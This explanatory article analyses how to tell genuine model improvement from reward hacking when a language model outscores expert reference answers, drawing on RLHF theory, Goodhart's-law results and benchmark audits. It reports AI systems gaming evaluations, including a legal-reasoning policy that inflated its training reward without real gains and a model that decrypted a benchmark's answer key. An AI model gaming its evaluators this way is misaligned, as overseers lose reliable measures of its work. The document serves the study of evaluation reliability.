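# Telling real improvement from evaluator exploitation when a model outscores its reference answers

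## What it means to outscore a reference answer

Developers train language models in part by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. To measure progress, they often compare the model's answers with reference answers from experts or another trusted source. Sometimes the model scores higher. It may have written better answers than the references, or it may have learned what the scoring procedure wrongly rewards, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

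The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The evaluator is whatever produces the score: a person, a second language model acting as judge, a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) with its grader, a suite of software tests, or a reward model, which is trained on preferences to give answers a numerical score. True quality is how good an answer is by the standard the overseers care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats every kind of evaluator as an imperfect stand-in for true quality. Reward models reduce many human values to one number, AI judges have their own blind spots, and checkers of final answers do not assess how the model reached them.

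Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual training sequence. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. Then they ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model that tends to give the preferred answer the higher number. Finally, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the high-scoring ones.

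If nothing limits it, that last stage can move the policy far from the kind of answer on which the developers fitted the reward model. So they usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model (the policy before this training). The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the policy dropped answers that made up half of the starting model's probability and kept the rest in their old proportions, the KL divergence would be log 2, about 0.69.

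Papers often call the starting model the "reference policy", a confusing name because it has nothing to do with reference answers. The starting model can respond to any prompt, whereas a reference answer is one text for one prompt. A policy can improve greatly on its starting model and still fall short of the expert.

Developers can also seek a high score without training the model. In best-of-n, they draw n answers from the model and keep the one the evaluator scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. With a perfect evaluator, best-of-four keeps the first. If the evaluator ties all four, the choice is random and the average quality is about 0.74. If an evaluator scored the first three correctly but overrated the last by 0.30, best-of-four would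 keep the worst answer, with a score of 0.98.

### Splitting the gap

Call the score minus the true quality the evaluator's error. Then the gap between the two scores splits exactly in two:

score of policy's answer − score of reference = (gap in true quality) + (gap in evaluator error)

This is true by definition, and versions of it appear throughout the literature. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a toy case in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" that is the same error with the opposite sign.

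Suppose a reward model gives the reference answer a 2 and the policy's answer a 5, and the reference's score is correct. Here are three situations that would produce this 3-point gap.

| True quality of the policy's answer | Gap in true quality | Gap in evaluator error | Score gap | Win rate if judges could see true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 73% |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 27% |

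A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's answer. The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the standard statistical model of preferences behind reward models. Under this model, when two answers are d points apart, a person picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). The reward model predicts a 95% win rate in every row. In the bottom row, judges who could see true quality would pick the reference nearly three times out of four.

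The evaluator can also misjudge the reference. For example, it might correctly score a policy answer written in full paragraphs but underrate an equally good, terse expert reference by 3 points. The gap is again 3, with no gain in quality. The score of 5 also means nothing on its own. Liu and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every score changes no comparison, so a reward model fitted to comparisons determines only the differences between scores.

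To quantify the error, researchers need a second measurement that they trust more than the first. On arithmetic problems, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) subtracts the share of exactly correct answers from the judge's pass rate. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) works in open-ended domains, where no exact answer exists, so it subtracts a stronger judge's score instead. It acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

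### What can produce a winning score

A model may outscore a reference answer because its answer is better. For example, its summary might include the main caveat that an expert's summary left out. Human readers have preferred some models' summaries to human-written ones, and in blind comparisons professionals have sometimes picked the model's work over a colleague's.

Exploitation, also called reward hacking, means raising the score through the evaluator's errors. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a nearly pure case in legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the training reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward hovered around zero. In the second half of training, the training reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The text had changed on the surface, with every feature the reward favoured shifting in the favoured direction. The experimenters had built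 that reward around surface features, so the run shows that the two rewards can diverge almost completely, but not how often this happens. Mixtures of real improvement and exploitation are probably more typical. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that both grow together as the score rises.

Exploitation feeds on false positives. An evaluator's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the rate depends on whose wrong answers they are. A judge that passes 5% of the starting model's mistakes may pass far more of the trained policy's, because training favours exactly the mistakes that pass. (Some papers use another denominator. The false-positive figures that Mahmoud and colleagues give for their graders are shares of all judgments, right and wrong together, which makes them look smaller.)

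Third, the reference may have been poor or wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited 308 apparent model errors across six benchmarks. They traced 194 to the benchmark (a wrong reference solution, or a question without a unique answer), 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One question asked for the energy of a quantum system without stating a convention, and the two natural conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference gave the same value as (√6/18)P.

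If a reference answer is wrong, a grader that requires agreement with it will fail a correct answer from the model, while an evaluator that judges both answers on their merits will correctly prefer the model's. The model's answer really is better, but the gap is large because the reference is bad, and an ordinary answer would have won too. The win is therefore weak evidence that the model is better than a competent expert.

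A top score can also reflect luck. Every test has a limited set of questions, so reporting the best result from many models or versions selects for luck as well as ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, ranked all 173 models again, and recorded how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set, repeating this 5,000 times. After rescaling to the full benchmark, they estimated that the top score was inflated by 0.9 percentage points. Correcting for this lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

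The effect is much larger with small tests. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let models rewrite their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored better. When the same 16 test questions were reused each round, the final score overstated accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for 256 questions. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

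Testing the model on new questions shows whether it outscored the reference answers by luck, because luck doesn't carry over. But if the same evaluator grades the new answers, the test won't detect exploitation, because the evaluator will make the same mistakes again.

Finally, the model may have already seen the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact task text for some problems. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A skilled engineer who had never seen those notes could have written a sound fix and failed. In such cases, the model's answer may be as good as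 its score suggests, but it doesn't show that the model would do as well on a problem whose solution it has not seen.

A poor reference and a lucky draw are faults of the measurement, not the model. Exploitation starts as a fault of the measurement but becomes one of the model, because a policy that has learned to satisfy a bad grader continues to behave the same way after someone replaces the grader. Access to the answers is a fault of the test when the solutions were in the training data, but when the model obtains them itself, its conduct is a separate finding alongside the weakness of the test. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (OECD, 2026) reports such a case, in which the model identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

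### What the evaluator sees

The likely explanation depends on whether the evaluator sees the reference answer. Without it, the evaluator can rely only on its own knowledge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges rating single answers without a reference default to generous marks, because most answers look strong in isolation.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 judges on five sets of human-labelled comparisons. The judges agreed with the human choice 79.1% of the time when given a reference and instructions for using it, against 72.3% with a basic prompt and no reference. But under those instructions, the judge must also discourage content that goes beyond the reference, so a model will lose marks for adding something true that the reference's author didn't know.

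Judges also do not always follow the reference they are given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked judges to mark by the reference given. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would give. GPT-5 lost only about two points, so this weakness may be fading. Overriding the reference is also the right thing to do when the reference is false and the judge's own answer is correct.

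Training can also reward a model for beating the reference. In *Echo-N1* (2025), the reward is the estimated probability that the policy's answer beats a fixed reference. Compared with scoring each answer alone, this delayed the start of reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but did not prevent it.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge looks at two answers and picks one, while absolute scoring rates each answer separately on a scale. The evidence on which is safer is mixed. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a judge had ranked lower and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. About 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, against 9% with absolute scores. But Landesberg found that a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values and tied 67% of the pairs it faced. On a matched set of pairs, asking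 the same judge to compare directly raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21% to 61%. Absolute scores may be steadier partly because they are coarse, which would help reconcile the two results, since a scale too coarse to register flattery will also miss real differences.

### Why neither simple rule works

Treating the reference as a ceiling, with no credit for anything above it, would discard three points of real quality in the top row of the table. Where the references are wrong, the rule is worse because it penalises the model for being right. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and models' scores rose by 7 to 10 points overall and by 30 to 40 on the items that had errors. After the physicists' audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of the same exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, though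 the second score covers fewer questions because the auditors removed the defective ones.

The opposite rule, counting every win as progress, would have approved the legal model above. It does more damage in training than in a one-off comparison. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the score into a true part with weight α and a spurious part with weight 1 − α. Suppose the evaluator is fairly good (α = 0.8), the penalty is light (λ = 0.1), and one of two equally good answers scores a full point higher on the spurious part. That answer's probability relative to the other then grows by a factor of e^2, about 7.4. The paper also works through a case in which training makes the answers worse even though the reward had looked predictive beforehand.

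The same evaluator can be both too harsh and too lenient, so a developer cannot choose between the rules by deciding once which error it makes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct code over details the instructions never mention, while others check so little that an unfinished fix passes.

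## What a high score can show by itself

An overseer who rejects both rules still has to decide how much of a winning score to believe. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the overseer knows how true quality and evaluator error vary from answer to answer. The score is S = V + X, where V is the true quality of the policy's answer and X is the evaluator's error. The reference is at 0 on both the score and quality scales, so S is the margin by which the policy's answer outscored the reference and V is the margin by which it is really better. The overseer needs to calculate E[V|S], the average true quality of all answers that get the score S.

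### Normal errors

Suppose V follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is also normal, independent of V, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Scores then have variance 1 + σ², of which quality contributes 1, and quality accounts on average for that same share of every score:

E[V|S] = S / (1 + σ²)

With σ = 0.5, the overseer should believe 80% of any score. Neyman (2023) applies the formula to medical trials in *How much do you believe your results?* If a trial's noise is as large as the spread among treatments, a reader should believe half the measured benefit. If the noise is three times as large, the reader should believe a tenth, so a result of 10 points suggests a treatment only one standard deviation above average.

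The discount can be severe, but it is the same at every score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, by examining the correlation between score and quality among only the top scorers. With normal errors, that correlation falls slowly towards zero as the selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign because expected quality keeps rising. A weak correlation among the best-scoring answers therefore does not prove exploitation.

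Majka and El-Mhamdi also let quality and error depend on each other. If quality has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, the share of the score to believe becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). An evaluator that overrates bad answers has a negative c. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so answers with higher scores are worse on average, even though every distribution is normal. This can happen only when errors vary more than quality, a case Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out by assumption.

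### The optimizer's curse

A model's score also tends to be too high when the model was chosen for having the top score. Smith and Winkler (2006) prove in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take estimates at face value and pick the option with the highest one should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This holds even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one with a lucky error.

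The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average disappointment for equally good options at about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about two with 30. If a model writes 30 answers, each exactly as good as the reference, and submits the one the evaluator scores highest, it will outscore the reference by about a point on average when σ = 0.5. The reference's score has no such upward bias, because the reference is a single text that nobody picked for its score.

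The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the faulty simulation figures behind this observation, and the new figures show the same pattern.

The optimizer's curse inflates the top answer's estimated quality, but that answer may still be the best choice. If all the errors are normal and equally large, the top scorer still has the highest expected quality, and the overseer only has to shrink its score. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment. E[V|S], the expected quality given the score, is one example. After the adjustment, the number of candidates no longer matters. An answer that scored 3 has the same expected quality whether it was the only draw or the best of a thousand.

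Choosing by raw results does go wrong when some trials are noisier than others. In one of Neyman's scenarios, a researcher has a thousand precise trials and a thousand noisy ones, and can fund ten treatments. The ten best raw results all come from the noisy trials. After the adjustment, the ten most promising treatments almost certainly all come from the precise trials.

### Rare large errors

An evaluator may be roughly right nearly always but badly wrong occasionally. Suppose quality still has a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in 99% of answers and 5 in the other 1%. The overseer sees only the score and has to infer which kind of error it probably contains.

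For an answer with an ordinary error, scores have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and expected quality is S/1.25, or 0.8S. For an answer with a large error, scores have variance 1 + 25 = 26, and expected quality is only S/26. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the error is of the large kind:

odds = (0.01/0.99) × √(1.25/26) × exp[(S²/2)(1/1.25 − 1/26)] ≈ 0.0022 × e^(0.381 S²)

If p is the corresponding probability, odds/(1 + odds), then

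E[V|S] = (1 − p) × 0.8S + p × S/26

At a score of 4, the odds are 0.0022 × e^6.09, or about 0.98, so p is 49%. Expected quality is 0.505 × 3.2 + 0.495 × 0.15 = 1.69.

| Score | Chance of a large error | Expected true quality | Chance the answer really beats the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.58 | over 99% |
| 3 | 6% | 2.25 | 97% |
| 4 | 49% | 1.69 | 78% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.23 | 59% |

Expected quality peaks at about 2.3, near a score of 3.3, and then falls sharply, because large errors produce high scores far more often than good answers do. Above a score of about 5.6 it rises again, by 1/26 of a point for each point of score. An answer would need to score about 60 to have the same expected quality as one that scored 3.3.

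A score of 6 barely changes the overseer's estimate of the answer's quality, and it isn't evidence that the answer is bad. The overseer still expects the answer to be about as good as the reference, with slightly better than even odds that it is better.

The overseer may not know how large errors can get. Neyman models this by giving each trial an unknown amount of noise, usually between 1 and 3 but sometimes much more. Expected quality then peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and stays below that for higher results. No result would raise a reader's estimate of the treatment's quality into the top quarter.

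Training can also raise the 1% share in the example, because it favours answers that the evaluator overrates. If the share rises to 20% and nothing else changes, the expected quality of an answer that scores 3 falls from 2.25 to 0.97. An overseer who measured the evaluator's errors only on the starting model's answers would still expect 2.25, more than twice the correct figure.

### How the tail of the error decides the limit

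The mix of quality and error in even higher scores depends on how quickly large errors become rare, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains. With normal distributions, values become much rarer with each step away from the mean. Of those at least four standard deviations above it, fewer than 1% reach five. A very high score then most likely combines fairly high quality with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, values a step further out are not much rarer, so a very high score most likely comes almost entirely from one component. If the error has the heavier tail, that component is the error.

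For quality that has an upper limit and errors independent of it, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out where expected quality ends up as the score grows:

- Normal errors: it approaches the best possible quality.
- Laplace errors, which become rare at a steady exponential rate: it levels off somewhere between the average and the best.
- Heavier-tailed errors, such as those following a power law: it returns to the average, as if nobody had looked at the score.

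An overseer cannot tell which case applies from a good overall correlation between score and quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the correlation is 0.99 and errors follow a thick-tailed power law, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates by score may already be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.99, their rule of thumb allows a selection as strict as one in tens of billions.

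These results describe limits, which can mislead in the range that matters. The mixture in the worked example is light-tailed because it consists of two normal distributions. Its expected quality eventually rises without bound, but that expected quality drops by nine-tenths between scores of 3.3 and 5.6.

### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

The KL penalty is supposed to contain such errors by keeping the policy close to the starting model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

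Their proof builds a policy that cheats rarely and enormously. Pick a very high score t, and have the policy give answers scoring above t with probability c/t, leaving its other answers in their old proportions. Those rare answers contribute at least c points to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(S > t)]

where P(S > t) is the chance that the starting model produces such an answer. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises. Suppose P(S > t) = 1/t³ and the policy is to gain at least 10 points. With t = 10,000, one answer in a thousand has to cheat and the KL divergence is about 0.02. With t = 1,000,000, it is one answer in 100,000 and the divergence is about 0.0003. For comparison, discarding half of the starting model's probability costs 0.69.

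A second theorem shows that if true quality is light-tailed, a policy that has barely moved from the starting model has barely changed in average quality. Together, the theorems imply that some policies have an arbitrarily high average score, almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no real improvement. Neither theorem assumes that error and quality are independent.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring converse. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's true quality grows without bound as the developer weakens the penalty.

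The threat to actual training is less clear. The theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They also found little sign of heavy tails in two small open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normal, though its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for texts that Starling overrated found almost none. Inserting the best one into 1% of Llama's answers would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by only 0.03 points. Still, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the models were small.

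Light-tailed errors don't ensure that a high score reflects high quality if the errors depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they do in practice. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal. The evaluator is exactly right about answers with quality outside the range −1 to 1, and its errors on answers inside that range are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre answer, because an error that large is far more common than an answer that good.

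Gui and colleagues generalise the point. If the evaluator's errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on an answer's quality, then in the limit the highest scores go to answers of the quality it scores most erratically. If those are bad answers, picking the top scorer can do worse than picking at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where bad answers get the large errors and quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which reverses the usual rule about tails.

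Dependence also best explains a mismatch that Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Reward models appear to have light tails, but earlier experiments had found that true quality fell as training on a reward model continued. A critical review posted under Thomas and Kwa's essay makes the objection more concrete by noting that an expert usually judges an ordinary proposal soundly, but a proposal full of superhumanly clever manipulation would make that judgment unreliable, and the resulting error would not resemble independent noise.

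### Errors among the best answers

Since training favours high scores, mistakes about high-scoring answers should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this precise. They rank the starting model's answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose that the evaluator shuffles the ranks. An answer of true rank v receives the score f(v), and the scores are still spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy's average true rank is

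∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/λ) du / [λ(e^(1/λ) − 1)]

where f⁻¹(u) is the true rank of the answer that scored u. This average is also the policy's win rate against the starting model. The KL divergence does not depend on f, so every shuffle costs the same, and only the quality it buys differs.

The factor e^(u/λ) gives the top of the scale its weight. With λ = 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the evaluator's top tenth and less than 1% from its bottom half. Zhang and colleagues compare two kinds of faulty evaluator. One, "top c% wrong", reverses the order of the best c% of answers and ranks the rest correctly. The other, "worst c% wrong", reverses the order of the worst c%. Taking c as 50 and λ as 0.1, the formula gives these win rates:

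| Evaluator | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Every answer ranked correctly | 90% |
| Worst 50% in reverse order | 90% |
| Top 50% in reverse order | 60% |

In the last case, weakening the penalty further lowers the win rate back towards 50%. Zhang and colleagues also find that an evaluator that correctly ranks only the top 10% of answers, and misgrades the rest, soon gets close to the best achievable result.

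The damage depends on which answers the evaluator scores highest. If it only reverses the ranking of the best tenth, even unlimited optimization ends at the 90th percentile of the starting model's answers, which is still a large improvement. If it instead gave its highest scores to the worst 1% of answers, about 63% of the trained policy's answers would come from that 1% with λ = 0.01.

The theorem assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always tie. It doesn't cover evaluators that prefer the longer or more flattering of two equally good answers, and exploiting such preferences is a large part of evaluator exploitation in practice. The point about weighting should still hold for these evaluators because it comes from the training objective, but the exact win rates probably won't.

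### The rubric experiment

Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve an evaluator where, according to the theorem, the harm occurs. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt. To refine a rubric, it also received two answers from a stronger source, looked for what distinguished them, and turned the difference into new criteria. In one medical example, two strong answers had tied until the refined rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them called for.

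The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another version used 16 varied answers per prompt from several strong models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base against each set of rubrics, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of the stronger Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers |
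|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The accuracy columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. Ties counted as mistakes, so a figure below 50% does not mean the rubric did worse than guessing. Refining the rubric on one great pair improved accuracy more on the stronger answers, while refining it on one good pair helped more on the weaker ones. The great pair produced the better policy. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or those refined once peaked early and then deteriorated quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined on several diverse great pairs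 declined much later.

This fits the theorem, though not perfectly. The diverse rubrics trained the best policies even though they were slightly less accurate on strong answers than the rubrics from four great pairs, so accuracy on strong answers cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the outcome, so the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences in taste between two judges wouldn't affect the comparison. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written rubrics, offers some outside support. Policies trained with the diverse rubrics scored 0.351 on it, compared with 0.300 for those trained with the initial rubrics.

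### When quality has a heavy tail too

So far, we have assumed that only errors can occasionally be extreme. But a policy might also occasionally produce an answer far better than anything the reference's author could write, such as a new proof or a correct diagnosis that the experts missed. A commenter on Neyman's essay objects that if the best option is ten standard deviations above the mean, normally distributed errors will hardly affect the estimate of its value.

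If quality in the worked example also has a standard deviation of 5 in 1% of answers, an extreme score becomes much stronger evidence of quality. Expected quality hardly changes at scores of 2 and 3, but it rises from 1.69 to 2.44 at a score of 4 and from 0.23 to about 3.1 at a score of 6.

Almost no answer that scores 6 has a true quality near that average of 3.1. The chances are about even that it is a breakthrough, with a true quality near 6, or an ordinary answer that the evaluator badly misjudged, with a true quality near 0. Thomas and Kwa describe the same pattern when quality and error have equally heavy tails, so that one or the other accounts for nearly all of an extreme score. Discounting the score by half would be wrong nearly every time, so the overseer needs to look at the answer.

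Bayesian statisticians deliberately choose how much an extreme observation should affect their conclusions. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) assumes errors with very heavy tails, so that a wild observation has no influence on the conclusion. Someone who treats every extreme score as exploitation has in effect made this assumption. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) puts the heavy tails in the prior beliefs instead, so that surprising data override them, which is in effect what someone assumes when they treat every extreme score as a discovery.

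### What an overseer would need to know

The overseer would need to know how often the evaluator makes large errors on the trained policy's answers, whether those errors fall mainly on bad answers, and how often the policy produces something exceptional on this kind of task. The overseer can't learn this from the scores alone. The example with 1% large errors and no breakthroughs produces almost the same distribution of scores as a case with 1% breakthroughs and no large errors, but the expected quality of an answer that scores 6 is 0.23 in the first case and 5.9 in the second.

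Some methods nevertheless work from the scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses each prompt's highest-scoring candidates to estimate how heavy the tail of the reward is, then sets how cautiously to optimize based on that estimate. Taking fewer candidates keeps the estimate focused on the tail but makes it noisier. Gui and colleagues tested whether a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, could predict where limiting the number of candidates would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.36. A measure that used the true correctness of the top-scoring answers reached 0.98, though the evaluator's ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97.

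The same researchers provide some evidence on how common bad tails are. Across 13 reward models and five types of task, they found six combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, in which the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. But these pools held 32 answers per prompt, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a drop in quality when choosing from more answers than it holds. The result of choosing the best of n answers depends mainly on the top 1/n of the distribution, so a fault confined to one answer in 10,000 has almost no visible effect until n approaches 10,000.

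Random spot checks have the same problem. In the worked example, only about one answer in 430 scores above 4, and more than nine in ten of those do so because of a large error. An overseer who carefully checked 1,000 random answers would see two or three that score above 4.

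## Conditions for surpassing the reference, and rewards capped at its score

An expert chose to write the reference answer rather than another one, and that choice gives an overseer evidence about true quality that doesn't come from the evaluator's scores. The strength of this evidence depends on how close the expert comes to the best possible answer.

### Treating the expert as the best

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations, which are records of an expert's behavior, and looks for a reward that would explain them. Its classical form assumes that the expert behaves optimally, so it accepts a reward only if no other policy scores higher than the expert under it.

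Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's accuracy and its length, with weights a and b. The expert's answer has accuracy 0.9 and length 0.3, while a rival answer has accuracy 0.7 and length 0.9. The expert scores at least as high as the rival only if

0.9a + 0.3b ≥ 0.7a + 0.9b, which simplifies to a ≥ 3b

With both weights at 1, the rival would win 1.6 to 1.2, so the method would reject those weights. Under this assumption, any policy that outscores the expert shows that the inferred reward is wrong.

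This justifies treating the reference as a ceiling, but only if the assumption holds. If the expert forgot a caveat that the policy remembered, the method would assign no value to that caveat. Many different rewards also satisfy the assumption, including a reward of zero for everything, because then no policy outscores any other.

Newer theory allows for imperfect experts, but its goal is still only to match them. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with many acceptable answers, where the learner sees one expert answer per question and no rewards. Its method finds a policy whose average true reward is at least the expert's minus a small margin ε. If the experts are always right, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε and to the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. The policy may outperform the expert,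 but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Joshi and colleagues also consider tasks where an answer earns either full credit or none. If the reference earns full credit, no answer can beat it, so an evaluator that prefers the policy's answer either has made a mistake or is measuring something other than correctness.

### When a policy is sure to beat the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition under which a learned policy must do better than the demonstrator. They consider an agent that earns a reward at every step. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is called the discount, and the return is the total. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the agent's situation, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The learned policy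 has a higher true return than the demonstrator if

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2ε_max / (1 − γ)

J* is the best possible true return and J_D is the demonstrator's, so the left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. ε_max is the learned reward's largest error in any situation. ε_Φ is the feature-matching error, which is the largest difference between the learned policy and the truly optimal one in any feature's total over time, using the same discount.

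The proof bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimum. Differences in features add at most ε_Φ to this shortfall, because the weights add up to no more than 1. Errors in the reward total at most ε_max/(1 − γ) along any one path. The bound doubles this second term to cover the worst case, where the learned reward is too low for the optimal policy and too high for the learned policy at every step. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than the resulting total, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator.

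With a discount of 0.9, a largest reward error of 0.01 and a feature-matching error of 0.3, the right side is

0.3 + 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

The demonstrator's shortfall must therefore exceed 0.5. If each step's true reward lies between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 10, so 0.5 is 5% of the maximum. Increasing the reward error to 0.05 raises the required shortfall to 1.3.

A language model's answer can count as a single step, which sets the discount to 0. The guarantee then applies only if the expert falls short of the best possible answer by more than the feature-matching error plus twice the evaluator's largest error on any possible answer. If the evaluator overrates even one possible answer by 4 points, the expert has to be more than 8 points below the best possible answer.

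The condition is sufficient for beating the demonstrator, but a policy can easily do so without meeting it. An evaluator that overrated every answer by exactly 4 points would still rank them correctly, yet the theorem would require a shortfall of 8. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so the theorem never applies to them, even in the benign case described earlier.

An overseer rarely knows any of the theorem's terms, because measuring the shortfall requires the best possible answer and measuring the errors requires the true reward. The theorem is more useful for showing what makes a real win plausible. If the reference was careless or hurried, much better answers are possible. Little improvement is possible on an excellent reference, so even small evaluator errors can account for a win.

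### What rankings add

Overseers who can't write the best answer can often say which of two answers is better. Brown and colleagues show why this helps. Suppose an expert always takes the best of three actions, and one of the remaining two is far worse than the other. A reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for both alternatives explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. But if the best action stops being available, a policy trained on that reward may take the disastrous one, because both alternatives score 0. Ranking the two alternatives rules this reward out.

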